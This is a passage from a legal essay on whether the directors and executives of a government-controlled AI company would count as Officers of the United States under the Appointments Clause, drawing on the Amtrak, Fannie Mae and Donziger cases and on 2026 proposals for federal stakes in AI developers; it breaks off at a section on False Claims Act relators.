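# Officer or employee: the constitutional status of directors and executives of a government-run AI developer

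## The Appointments Clause and the ways the government could run an AI company

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, sets out who may choose the people who wield federal power. It applies to "Officers of the United States", including Cabinet secretaries, ambassadors, federal judges and many less visible officials. Most people who work for the federal government are not officers in this sense, and neither are people who work for private companies.

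In 2026, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed that the government own part of the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government took over such a company, or bought a stake that gave it seats on the board, some of the directors and executives might become Officers of the United States. The usual corporate way of choosing them might then be unconstitutional. No court has ruled on the question for an AI company, so any answer has to rely on analogies to cases about other kinds of officials.

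### What the Clause requires

The President nominates officers of the United States and appoints them if the Senate agrees. For "inferior" officers, Congress may instead pass a law that lets the President alone, a court or the head of a department make the appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has called these the "exclusive means" of appointing an officer.

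The Appointments Clause divides a power that the framers thought dangerous for one person or body to hold alone. Congress can create an office and set its duties, pay and term, but it cannot choose who fills it. The President chooses, but the Senate must consent to appointments to the highest posts. This requirement is meant to discourage careless or corrupt choices and to let the public see who is to blame for a bad one. The framers expected that Senate approval of every officer would become inconvenient as the government grew, so they allowed an exception for lower offices. The exception permits only a short list of appointers, which stops Congress from scattering the appointment power among people whom voters can barely trace.

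A person connected with a federally controlled AI company could fall into any of four categories:

- A **principal officer** needs nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of independent agencies are the usual examples.
- An **inferior officer** does work that a principal officer directs and supervises at some level. Senate confirmation remains the default, and Congress must pass a law to allow one of the simpler methods.
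- An **employee** works for the federal government without being an officer. The Clause does not restrict who hires employees.
- A **private person** does not work for the government at all. Everyone at OpenAI or Anthropic starts here.

Neither a person's job title nor their place on an organization chart determines whether they are an officer or an employee under the Appointments Clause. A "director" of a federal AI company might be an employee, and a "senior adviser" might be an officer.

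An officer, as distinct from an employee, holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under the laws of the United States. The Supreme Court stated roughly this test in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), building on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). A position is continuing if its duties last and pass to the next holder. It is established by law if a statute creates or authorizes it, though lawyers disagree about how much the statute must specify. Significant authority is the hardest term to apply because the Court has never defined its outer limit. The powers the Court has recognized include making rules, enforcing the law and presiding over contested hearings, and none of them is much like training a language model or deciding when to release one.

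Before applying the test to a company's managers, a court would have to decide whether the company is part of the government for constitutional purposes. A corporation may be federal under the Constitution even if a statute calls it private. If the company is not federal, its managers would ordinarily remain private persons, however much power they have.

### What depends on the answer

Officer status first affects who may make the appointment. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive hires nearly everyone else. The Clause does not allow shareholders or chief executives to appoint officers, and it does not allow corporate boards to do so unless a court treats the board as the head of a department. So if the chief executive of a federal AI company were an officer, a board vote might not be enough to fill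 the job, and if the chief executive were a principal officer, it certainly would not be.

The other consequence is that the person's acts can be challenged in court. Someone who loses because of a decision can argue that the official who made it never validly held the post. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government violates the clause if it uses none of the permitted methods, or if it uses a method meant for inferior officers to fill a principal officer's post. A court that finds a violation may order a new proceeding or strike out the part of the statute that causes it. In *Buckley* the Supreme Court let a federal commission's past work stand and gave Congress a chance to repair the defect. Similar suits might arise over a federal AI company if its executives could, for example, set binding security rules for other developers or penalize a firm for breaking them.

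Congress can prevent much of this when it writes the statute. It can require Senate confirmation for the top posts, or reduce a post's duties and discretion until the holder no longer exercises significant authority. It can also leave the wording alone and see whether anyone sues, but that looks less attractive when the body at risk controls a technology on which other agencies rely.

There are separate legal questions about whether the President could dismiss these people at will, what distinguishes principal from inferior officers, and what a court should do about a faulty appointment.

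### Four forms of federal control

"Nationalization" is a loose term for what the government might do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range that begins with reporting duties, continues through model testing, control over releases and priority access for the military, and ends with formal seizure. Most of these measures do not bring the company under the Appointments Clause. For example, a developer might have to show its model to a federal agency before release. The agency's staff may include officers, but the developer's executives would still be private persons. Four arrangements go further than regulation.

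The first is a **seizure that leaves the company's managers in place**. The government takes control of a company by order or statute and tells the people who already run it to carry on under federal direction. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, his Secretary of Commerce called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. The Supreme Court soon held the seizure unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it, so the case is better known for limiting presidential power than for addressing the managers' status. If the government seized an AI company this way, the chief executive's status would be hard to determine because nobody appointed them to a federal post, there may be no statute describing the post, and the arrangement might be temporary.

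Congress creates a **chartered corporation** by statute, as it did with the passenger railway Amtrak. The charter would probably say how many directors there are, who selects them and how long they serve, so it would be fairly easy to identify positions established by law. The disputes would instead be about whether the corporation is part of the government and whether running it involves significant authority, since a chartered AI company might only develop models and sell access to them.

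A **government shareholding with board seats** appears to change the least. The company stays mostly in private hands, and one or more government representatives sit on its board beside directors whom other investors elected. Owning shares alone raises no appointments problem inside the company, because it does not put anybody in a post. The problem arises with the board seats. A government representative may be a federal official who attends board meetings as part of an existing job, or an outsider whom the government picked for the seat, and the two need not have the same status.

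The last form is a **laboratory inside a department**, with federal staff and a director who reports up the chain to a Cabinet secretary. The laboratory would clearly be part of the government and its researchers would be federal workers, so the only question would be which of them, if any, hold enough authority in a lasting post to be officers.

A company can move from one of these forms to another. A government might seize it in an emergency, run it for a year through its old managers and then ask Congress for a charter. The chief executive could keep the same office and duties throughout, even as the job's constitutional status changed.

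### How live the question was in 2026

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company is known to have come under federal control in any of these forms. But a contract dispute, followed by a series of proposals about shares, brought the government close enough to make the subject more than hypothetical.

The dispute was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree at a meeting on February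 24. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply its services without the restrictions.

Hegseth chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first such designation of an American company according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note for government contractors. The option he did not use, an order to supply a model on the government's terms, is more interesting for the Appointments Clause. Like a seizure that keeps the existing managers, it would have given the government considerable control over the product and left Anthropic's own executives in charge, but the government would not have taken over the company.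 Nothing in the threat, as the court recounts it, involved giving those executives a federal post.

The courts have since divided, in litigation that does not depend on who is an officer. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, with one judge dissenting. Both rulings can stand because there were two designations under different statutes, a point Anthropic (2026) made in its brief to the appeals court. The company then asked the appeals court to reconsider. That request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case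 Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies and said, "It would be a beautiful thing." Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials for months, and that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, by the Cato Institute's estimate. The best known is the chipmaker Intel, of which the government owns just under 10%.

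Within weeks, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that OpenAI was also in talks about giving the government 5%, although a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. According to the same article, the government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, an existing law on semiconductor subsidies, whereas a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress. If the deal came with board seats, that act would be the natural place to specify who fills them. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

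In his latest clear statement, an interview on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants something much larger and compulsory. A bill his office announced on June 18 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* would give the public a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. Congress had not enacted it by early December. Others advocate outright nationalization, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who called for it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

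Opponents object to partial government ownership as well as full ownership. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes, and rejects both. Thierer mainly argues that officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead, and that competition makes these decisions better. Thierer would deal with the risks and the windfall through general regulation and broad taxes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. These policy arguments group together arrangements that the Appointments Clause treats differently. A 5% holding without a board seat, for example, creates no federal post,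 even though it may well distort the market as Thierer fears.

The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalization. Unless a sudden jump in capabilities changed the politics, it expected an arrangement like the defense industry's, with private owners, classified work and government priority in a crisis. If that forecast holds, most people at the AI companies will remain private persons, and the Appointments Clause will matter mainly for any directors the government places on their boards.

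## When a company counts as part of the federal government

Only someone who holds a federal position can be an officer of the United States. If OpenAI or Anthropic stayed private for constitutional purposes, its chief executive could take daily instructions from the Pentagon and still fall outside the Appointments Clause.

A post can be federal even when the arrangement around it looks private. A Treasury official who sits on a private company's board still has the Treasury job and whatever authority comes with it. Congress also cannot make a federal post private by hiring its holder under a contract. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions guide the executive branch, gave an extreme example in a 2007 opinion that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Congress could not avoid the Clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department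 and then pointing out that no law had created an office of Attorney General. Most people at an AI company, though, hold posts only in the company, so their status depends on the company's.

### The Amtrak test

The leading test comes from a dispute over an Amtrak billboard. Michael Lebron, who made displays about public issues, wanted to put one on the billboard, but Amtrak rejected it because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private companies. A federal appeals court ruled for Amtrak, noting that Congress had declared in the statute creating Amtrak that the railway would not be a government agency.

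The Supreme Court reversed in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), with one justice dissenting. The majority, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

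A special law is an act setting up one particular company. Founders form nearly all American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, by filing papers under a state's general incorporation law, but Congress created Amtrak through the Rail Passenger Service Act of 1970. The governmental objective was to stop passenger trains from disappearing, and Congress wrote detailed goals into the act. The act also let the President choose most of the board and set no end date for that power.

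Scalia gave full effect to the declaration that Amtrak was not a government agency, but only on matters that Congress controls. Congress may decide, for example, whether Amtrak has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which regulates how agencies make decisions, and it may take away the immunity from lawsuits that government bodies often have. But Congress cannot decide whether people have constitutional rights against Amtrak. If it could, the government could escape its most serious constitutional obligations by setting up a corporation. Scalia also relied on the fact that Congress, the courts and the public had long regarded corporations that the government created and controlled as parts of the government.

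So a company can be governmental for one legal purpose and separate for another. According to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Transit Looks Like a Corporation So It Can Be Sued*, the Supreme Court recently held that New Jersey's public transport operator did not share the state's immunity from suit, because the legislature had set it up as a separate corporate body responsible for its own obligations. That decision concerns who can be sued. A federal AI corporation might likewise lack immunity and still count as federal when a court considers how its leaders were appointed.

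The Amtrak test is fairly easy to apply to a chartered AI company. Suppose Congress created a national AI corporation to build models for defense and science, and gave the President permanent authority to appoint five of its nine directors. The corporation would be part of the government for constitutional purposes even if its charter called it private, required it to make a profit and listed its shares. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reached the same result for a corporation that Congress had chartered to help veterans start businesses. It was disputed whether that corporation was a "Government corporation" under a statute that affects which federal personnel laws apply, but OLC saw "little doubt" that it was part of the government under the Constitution.

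### From free speech to the separation of powers

Scalia confined the holding to the First Amendment. A court might have applied a different test under the Appointments Clause, because that clause has a different purpose, which is to divide power among the branches of government. A second Amtrak case largely removed that doubt.

In 2008 Congress gave Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration joint authority to issue "metrics and standards" for passenger service, including punctuality and the delays that freight railroads cause. Amtrak runs many of its trains on the freight companies' tracks, and their trade association sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the association. It reasoned that Amtrak was a private corporation, as the statute declared, and that Congress may not give a private corporation regulatory power.

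In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as governmental in judging whether the standards at issue were valid, although the statute said Amtrak was not part of the government. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, looked at who owned and ran the railway. The government held most of its stock. The nine-member board included the Secretary of Transportation and seven directors appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Congress set Amtrak's goals, required regular reports and paid large subsidies. Kennedy concluded that "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" prevailed over the statutory label.

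The freight railroads had challenged Amtrak's power because Amtrak was private. The Court's holding that Amtrak was governmental removed that objection but allowed another, because a governmental body that makes rules needs validly appointed leaders. Justice Samuel Alito raised this problem about Amtrak's leaders in a concurrence. A federal AI company with power over its competitors would be in the same position. Its lawyers could defend that power by arguing that the company was governmental, but that would invite questions about how its executives were appointed.

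The Court had already applied the Amtrak test in an appointments case five years earlier, though without much scrutiny. After a series of corporate accounting scandals, Congress created a five-member board in 2002 to regulate the firms that audit public companies. Under the statute, the board was a nonprofit corporation and its members were not government officials for statutory purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appointed all of them. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides agreed that the board was part of the government and that its members were officers of the United States. The justices accepted this and turned to the parties' dispute over how hard it was to remove the members.

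The case is weaker authority than its result suggests, because nobody contested the point. It does show that a nonprofit corporation outside the civil service can have constitutional officers. But the accounting board inspected firms, wrote rules and imposed discipline, as regulators do, so the decision is less useful for a company that mainly trains and sells AI models.

### The Justice Department's reading

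The Office of Legal Counsel drew these cases together in *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (January 2025), its guidance to the lawyers of every executive agency. It concluded that the Clause applies "when, and only when" a person or body is part of the federal government for constitutional purposes. Someone outside the government can therefore do important work under a federal statute for years without becoming an officer.

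The 2025 opinion was partly an attempt to reconcile two earlier OLC opinions that some readers thought conflicted. In 1996 OLC had used the Amtrak test to decide who was inside the government. Its 2007 opinion called it an "error" to conclude that the Clause never reaches people who are not federal employees. In both, OLC asked who actually created and controlled the body, regardless of the label Congress had chosen.

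Several groups fall outside the Clause on this reading. State officials who help carry out a federal program usually remain officers of their states. Private citizens who sue on the government's behalf over fraud, and keep part of the money, hold no federal position. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the members of a financial oversight board for Puerto Rico were not officers of the United States, because their duties were primarily local, even though Congress had created the board and the President appointed seven of its eight members. That exception is unlikely to apply to a national AI company, whose work would not be confined to one territory.

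OLC cautioned in a footnote that the exact wording of the Amtrak test "may not be appropriate in all circumstances," because the two Amtrak cases and the accounting board case all involved government corporations. The opinion does not give an example or propose other wording. The test clearly does not fit a laboratory inside a department, which has no charter or board of directors but which nobody would call private. A seized company is a much harder case.

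### A seized company that private founders created

Suppose Congress authorizes the President to take over a leading AI developer in an emergency, and federal officials then direct its research, decide which models it releases and can replace its board. The government runs the company by any ordinary standard, but the company may still be private under the wording of the Amtrak test, for two separate reasons.

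The company's origin is one obstacle to treating it as part of the government, because Congress did not create it. A court could answer that the takeover statute is itself a special law, and that a company the government acquires under such a law is no different from one that Congress founded. Some history supports this. In 1902 Congress authorized the President to buy out the French canal company in Panama, which owned stock in the Panama Railroad, and the purchases made the United States the railroad's only shareholder. *The Shareholder President*, by Strada, takes this episode from Scalia's survey of federal involvement in corporations. Scalia did not rule on the railroad's constitutional status, however, so the example only suggests that private origins need not prevent a company from counting as part of the government.

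There would probably also be a statute authorizing the acquisition, because under the U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations*, an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. If a court insisted that the government must have literally created the company, Congress could charter a new corporation and move the old company's staff, computers and models into it. It would be odd for the Constitution to apply only after that transfer, when the same officials had been giving the same orders to the same people before it. Scalia's warning about evasion through the corporate form is a good reason for a court not to make the Constitution's application depend on that step.

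The other obstacle is time. Courts have decided cases on this, most of them about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress created these two companies to support the mortgage market, but private investors owned them. When they came close to collapse in September 2008, the new Federal Housing Finance Agency put both into conservatorship, which meant that it ran them in place of their directors and shareholders. The Treasury put in enough money to keep them from defaulting. In return it received preferred stock and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock.

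Caroline Herron, a contractor at Fannie Mae, said the company had ended her work because she complained about waste in a federal mortgage relief program. Part of her case was a First Amendment claim, which required Fannie Mae to count as part of the government. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), Judge David Sentelle ruled against her for the D.C. Circuit. Nobody disputed that Congress had created Fannie Mae to serve governmental objectives, but the claim failed because federal control was not permanent. By statute, the federal conservator's purpose was to reorganize the company, rehabilitate it or wind up its affairs. Sentelle regarded that purpose as temporary even though no one had set an end date, which made federal control "indefinite but temporary."

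The ruling is stricter than it first appears, because Herron lost even though the trial court assumed in her favor that the government would never let Fannie Mae emerge from conservatorship as a private business. The court made that assumption instead of granting her request for evidence about what the government planned to do with the company.

Sentelle's second reason was that the agency had taken over Fannie Mae's own rights and powers, and so was acting in the place of a private company. That temporarily changed the agency's role but left Fannie Mae's status unchanged.

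Four years later, some Rhode Island homeowners tried again. Fannie Mae had foreclosed on their homes without going to court, as state law and their mortgage contracts allowed, and they argued that the Constitution entitled them to a hearing first. By then the conservatorship had lasted almost thirteen years. A trial judge in a related Rhode Island case had found federal control "effectively permanent," because only the government could decide to end it. Judge Sandra Lynch (2021), in *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, disagreed for the federal appeals court in Boston. She reasoned that the mortgage market is complicated and that a rescue could last a long time without becoming permanent control. The Treasury's right to buy 79.9% of the common stock didn't change the result, because nothing obliged the government to keep its interest forever.

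The homeowners' best argument was that the second Amtrak case, in 2015, had changed the test. If "practical reality" is what counts, they argued, a court should ask who runs Fannie Mae today. Lynch and Sentelle both rejected this. The Supreme Court had settled in 1995 that the government's control of Amtrak was permanent, so it had no reason to revisit the permanence requirement in 2015, and neither judge would assume that it had dropped the requirement without saying so. Lynch also cited similar rulings or statements from other appeals courts.

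### Whether practical control should be enough

Critics of these rulings have a fair point. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing after the trial court ruled against Herron, saw no difference between temporary and permanent control. He noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes* that the Constitution limits the government to some extent when it runs housing projects, universities and railways that a private owner could run, and it is not obvious why a planned exit should change that. A law review comment, *Are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac State Actors?*, argues more narrowly that indefinite control like the conservator's should satisfy the Amtrak test.

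The wording of the 1995 decision offers the critics some support. Scalia held that a corporation is governmental "where, as here," the conditions are present. Read strictly, this means that meeting the conditions is enough to make a company governmental, but not that a company lacking one of them must be private. But Scalia also contrasted Amtrak with companies that the government controls only temporarily, and distinguished an earlier case about Conrail, a freight railway whose board had a federal majority only while the company depended heavily on federal credit. The appeals courts have treated that contrast as part of the rule, which seems the more natural reading. OLC's footnote leaves the executive branch free to take a broader view but does not commit OLC to one.

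For an AI company, I would put more weight on the differences between a conservatorship and a seizure.

The statute in the mortgage cases was meant to restore companies to financial health. If Congress instead took over an AI developer to keep the most capable models under public control, that purpose would have no natural end, and a court could find permanent authority without departing from *Herron*. An emergency seizure that ended with the emergency would be much more like the conservatorship.

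The powers that a seized company's managers use also matter. Fannie Mae's conservator foreclosed on homes under ordinary mortgage contracts, and the homeowners did not allege that it had used any other power. An AI company's managers would be in a similar position if they only trained models and sold access to them. If the takeover statute also let them inspect rival developers or order a rival to stop a training run, they would have powers that no private company had before the seizure, and the argument that they merely stepped into a private company's shoes would not cover those powers.

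The plaintiffs in *Herron* and *Montilla* claimed individual rights and did not challenge appointments. A judge might think that permanence matters less when the issue is who may exercise federal power. No court appears to have accepted that distinction for a seized company, and the second Amtrak case weighs against it because Kennedy applied the existing test to a separation-of-powers question instead of devising a new one. A challenger today would probably lose if the seizure was plainly temporary and the managers had only ordinary business powers.

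Courts sometimes also hold a private company to the Constitution by attributing a particular act to the government, because officials compelled it or because public and private bodies were closely entwined. If the Pentagon ordered an AI company to cut off a critic's account, the critic might have a First Amendment claim. But that claim would concern only that decision, and would not make the executive who carried out the order a federal officer.

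### Where the Intel stake falls

The government's stake in Intel falls far short of making the company part of the federal government. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would acquire $8.9 billion of its common stock, or 9.9% of the company. This made the government Intel's largest shareholder. The stake was passive and came with no board seat, although Trump said the country now "fully owns and controls 10%" of the company.

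Intel therefore fails almost every part of the Amtrak test. Private founders created it, and the government cannot appoint any of its directors. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes the government's holding as a non-controlling minority stake. The golden share in US Steel gives the government a say over certain corporate decisions, but it does not make that company part of the federal government either.

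The Intel stake is unusual because the government can keep it indefinitely. Strada calls the purchase unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorizing legislation and no timetable for selling. The stake gives the government little control over Intel, and earlier holdings were often much larger. After the 2008 financial crisis the government held 77.9% of the voting stock of the insurer AIG and 56% of the lender GMAC, which gave it a great deal of control, but it meant to sell once the crisis had passed.

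A government holding may not be permanent even if it has no exit date. Under Lynch's reasoning, the question is whether anything requires the government to keep its interest, so a holding that officials can sell next year is hard to call permanent. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the administration would be an even easier case. A court would have to think harder about a holding like the 50% one in the Sanders bill, particularly if the statute barred the government from selling it. The size of a holding matters mainly because it affects how much power the government has over the board.

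### Private companies with federal powers

Congress can also give federal work to a company without taking control of it. It might ask a private AI developer, or a body set up by several developers, to write security standards for the industry. In OLC's view, the people who wrote the standards would not need appointments under the Clause. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits how much power they could have.

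The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Congress had set up a system in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum coal prices to a federal commission. The producers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Court upheld the system because the commission set the prices and supervised the boards, which functioned "subordinately" to it. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case as allowing private parties to hold even significant and continuing responsibilities, as long as a federal agency remains in charge.

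A more recent ruling, *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), separates this rule from the Appointments Clause. It concerned the body that runs Washington's two main airports and a toll road. Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority, and federal appointees were a minority of its board. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the Appointments Clause has "little relevance" to a body that is not federal, and examined the authority's role under the nondelegation rule instead. OLC has endorsed that approach. Members of Congress had once sat on a separate board that could review the authority's decisions, and the courts twice found that arrangement unconstitutional because Congress was controlling people who exercised federal power.

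Litigation over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has centered on how much supervision is enough. The authority, a private nonprofit overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety under a 2020 statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the authority's rules or write its own. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the amended law in 2023.

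In 2024 the New Orleans court upheld the authority's rulemaking power under the amended law but not its enforcement power, because the authority could investigate people, search their premises and penalize them, and the FTC generally became involved only afterward. The appeals court in St. Louis took a more favorable view of the same powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both 2024 rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its new decision about telephone subsidies. That decision allowed a private company to help run a federal fund because the company gave advice and made calculations while the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

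An AI standards body would make the same difficulty more acute, since the agency reviewing its work might know much less about the models than the companies did. Giving the agency power to reject or rewrite the standards would help satisfy the rule. If the body could also inspect laboratories and impose fines, the 2024 ruling from New Orleans suggests that a court might want the agency involved before a penalty took effect. The agency officials with final authority would need valid appointments, while the company executives who drafted the standards would remain private persons.

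## When a post is continuing rather than temporary

A federal post that is not continuing falls outside the Appointments Clause, even if it carries great power. An emergency seizure of an AI company is supposed to end, so this requirement could determine whether the managers the government leaves in charge are officers.

Many posts are plainly continuing. The administrative judges in *Lucia*, for example, held career appointments with duties and pay set by statute. A post can be continuing even when its holder has little work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) gives the example of a federal judge, who still holds a permanent post during a lull in cases. Posts with an end date or a single task are harder to classify. Courts have treated some of these as offices but not others, for reasons that go back to three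 nineteenth-century cases about a clerk, a surgeon and a merchant.

### The clerk, the surgeon and the merchant

In *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), a clerk to the federal assistant treasurer in Boston was charged under an embezzlement law that covered public officers. The Supreme Court held that he was a public officer. The term "office", it explained, "embraces the ideas of tenure, duration, emolument, and duties." Tenure is the holder's right to stay in the post, whether for a fixed term or until a superior decides otherwise. Duration is how long the work goes on, and an emolument is pay or some other gain from the post. The clerk's pay was fixed by law, his duties were permanent, and he would have kept his place if the assistant treasurer had left.

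The government paid a surgeon a fee for each examination he gave to people claiming federal pensions. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not an officer under a criminal statute, because his duties were "occasional and intermittent." Judge Elizabeth Branch reviewed the facts of *Germaine* in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), an appeals court ruling on whistleblowers. The surgeon might perform fifty examinations in a year or none. He did not have to keep a place of business, Congress made no regular appropriation for his pay, and if he refused to examine someone he lost only the fee.

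Both of those cases interpreted statutes, but the Court applied them to the Appointments Clause in *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890). An importer who disputed the customs value of goods could demand a second valuation by two people, one of them an experienced merchant chosen by the customs collector. If the two agreed, their figure was final. The Court unanimously rejected the argument that the merchant needed an officer's appointment. The merchant was picked for one case because he knew the goods. He had "no general functions" and could not act again unless he was chosen again.

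*Auffmordt* is the most useful of the three for an AI company, because the merchant was not an officer even though his decision could bind a private business. Presidents had acted on a similar understanding from the start. George Washington sent Gouverneur Morris to explore a trade treaty with Britain without asking the Senate to confirm him. Alexander Hamilton defended the commissioners under a 1794 treaty with Britain by arguing that the government had always been free to use "special Agents for special purposes."

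### Temporary posts that are still offices

Someone in a temporary job can still be an officer, as *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) shows. A 1978 ethics law allowed a court to appoint an independent counsel to investigate and prosecute senior officials, and the post ended when the counsel had finished. The Supreme Court described the role as temporary and meant "essentially to accomplish a single task," but still thought it "clear" that the counsel was an officer.

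The Court did not explain how a single task could amount to a continuing position, and nobody in the case disputed the point. OLC gave reasons in 2007, noting that an independent counsel could expect to serve for several years, hired a staff, and largely displaced the Justice Department within the area of the investigation. Branch put more weight on succession and pay. Alexia Morrison had inherited her jurisdiction from another independent counsel, James McKay, when he resigned, and independent counsels were on the public payroll.

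An older group of cases more closely resembles the seizure of a company. When a national bank became insolvent in the nineteenth century, the Treasury appointed a receiver, who took possession of the bank's property, collected the debts owed to it and, with a court's permission, sold its assets. In 1868 a defendant argued that a receiver's job was "occasional or transitory" and ended once the work was done. The receiver's side replied that the duties would continue if someone else became receiver. OLC found that the federal courts of the period uniformly treated receivers as officers.

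A bank receiver took charge of one private firm on the government's behalf for as long as the job lasted, as the manager of a seized AI developer would. The analogy is limited because the receiver cases depended on a statute about who could sue in federal court. A receiver also liquidated a failed business, whereas the manager of an AI developer would try to keep a successful one running.

### Three factors for a post that will end

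In its 2007 opinion, OLC drew on these cases and older state decisions for three factors to help determine whether a post that is not permanent is still continuing. First, the post should not be personal to its holder, so its duties should continue "though the person be changed," as Chief Justice John Marshall put it in *United States v. Maurice* (1823). Second, the post should not be fleeting, and the longer it lasts or is likely to last, the more it resembles an office. Third, its duties should be more than incidental to the regular operations of government.

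Nobody has set a minimum number of days for a post to count as continuing. Two nineteenth-century opinions by Attorneys General on related legal questions give some idea of the range. One, from 1898, concerned a commissioner who was to settle a fixed list of British claims over ships seized in the Bering Sea. The work might take a month or several months, and the Attorney General concluded that the post was too temporary to be an office. The other concerned the commission that Congress created in 1871 for the centennial exhibition of 1876. The commission was to end when the exhibition closed, but its members were officers for as long as they served.

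The main judicial test of the three factors came in *United States v. Donziger* (2022), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. A federal judge had found that Steven Donziger, a lawyer, used fraud to win a judgment of more than $8 billion against Chevron in Ecuador. After Donziger repeatedly disobeyed the judge's orders, including one to hand over his electronic devices, the judge referred him for prosecution for criminal contempt. The local US Attorney declined for lack of resources, so the judge appointed private lawyers as special prosecutors. Donziger argued that they were officers and that nobody in the executive branch was supervising them.

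The court agreed that the private prosecutors were officers. Their work did not depend on who did it, since the judge had first offered the case to the US Attorney and could have replaced them without ending the prosecution. They had already served for nearly three years. Their duties were not incidental, because prosecution is a core power of government. The court contrasted their work with the short, narrow tasks of the surgeon and the merchant, since a prosecutor may have to issue subpoenas, grant immunity, negotiate pleas and argue an appeal in a single case. But the court upheld Donziger's conviction because it also held that the Attorney General had enough power to supervise the prosecutors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

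The word "incidental" is the vaguest part of the test. Nineteenth-century judges seem to have used it to mean occasional, which adds little to asking whether a post is fleeting. In 2007, OLC read it instead as a way to stop Congress from evading the Clause with posts that expire and come back. If Congress let the office of Attorney General lapse every year and then reauthorized it, the Attorney General would presumably still be an officer.

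In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) made this more precise. It recommended asking whether officers have historically performed the duties of a new temporary post, and whether a single position would go on exercising those duties "in a largely unbroken chain across time." A series of short appointments could then count as one long one. But OLC was thinking mainly of a longstanding federal position that Congress might divide up, and it called all three factors "only guideposts."

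### Whether a whistleblower holds an office

The hardest recent dispute is about relators, the private citizens who sue on the government's behalf over fraud. The False Claims Act lets them keep up to 30% of the proceeds. The Justice Department can take over a case, but if it declines, the relator may pursue it alone for years.

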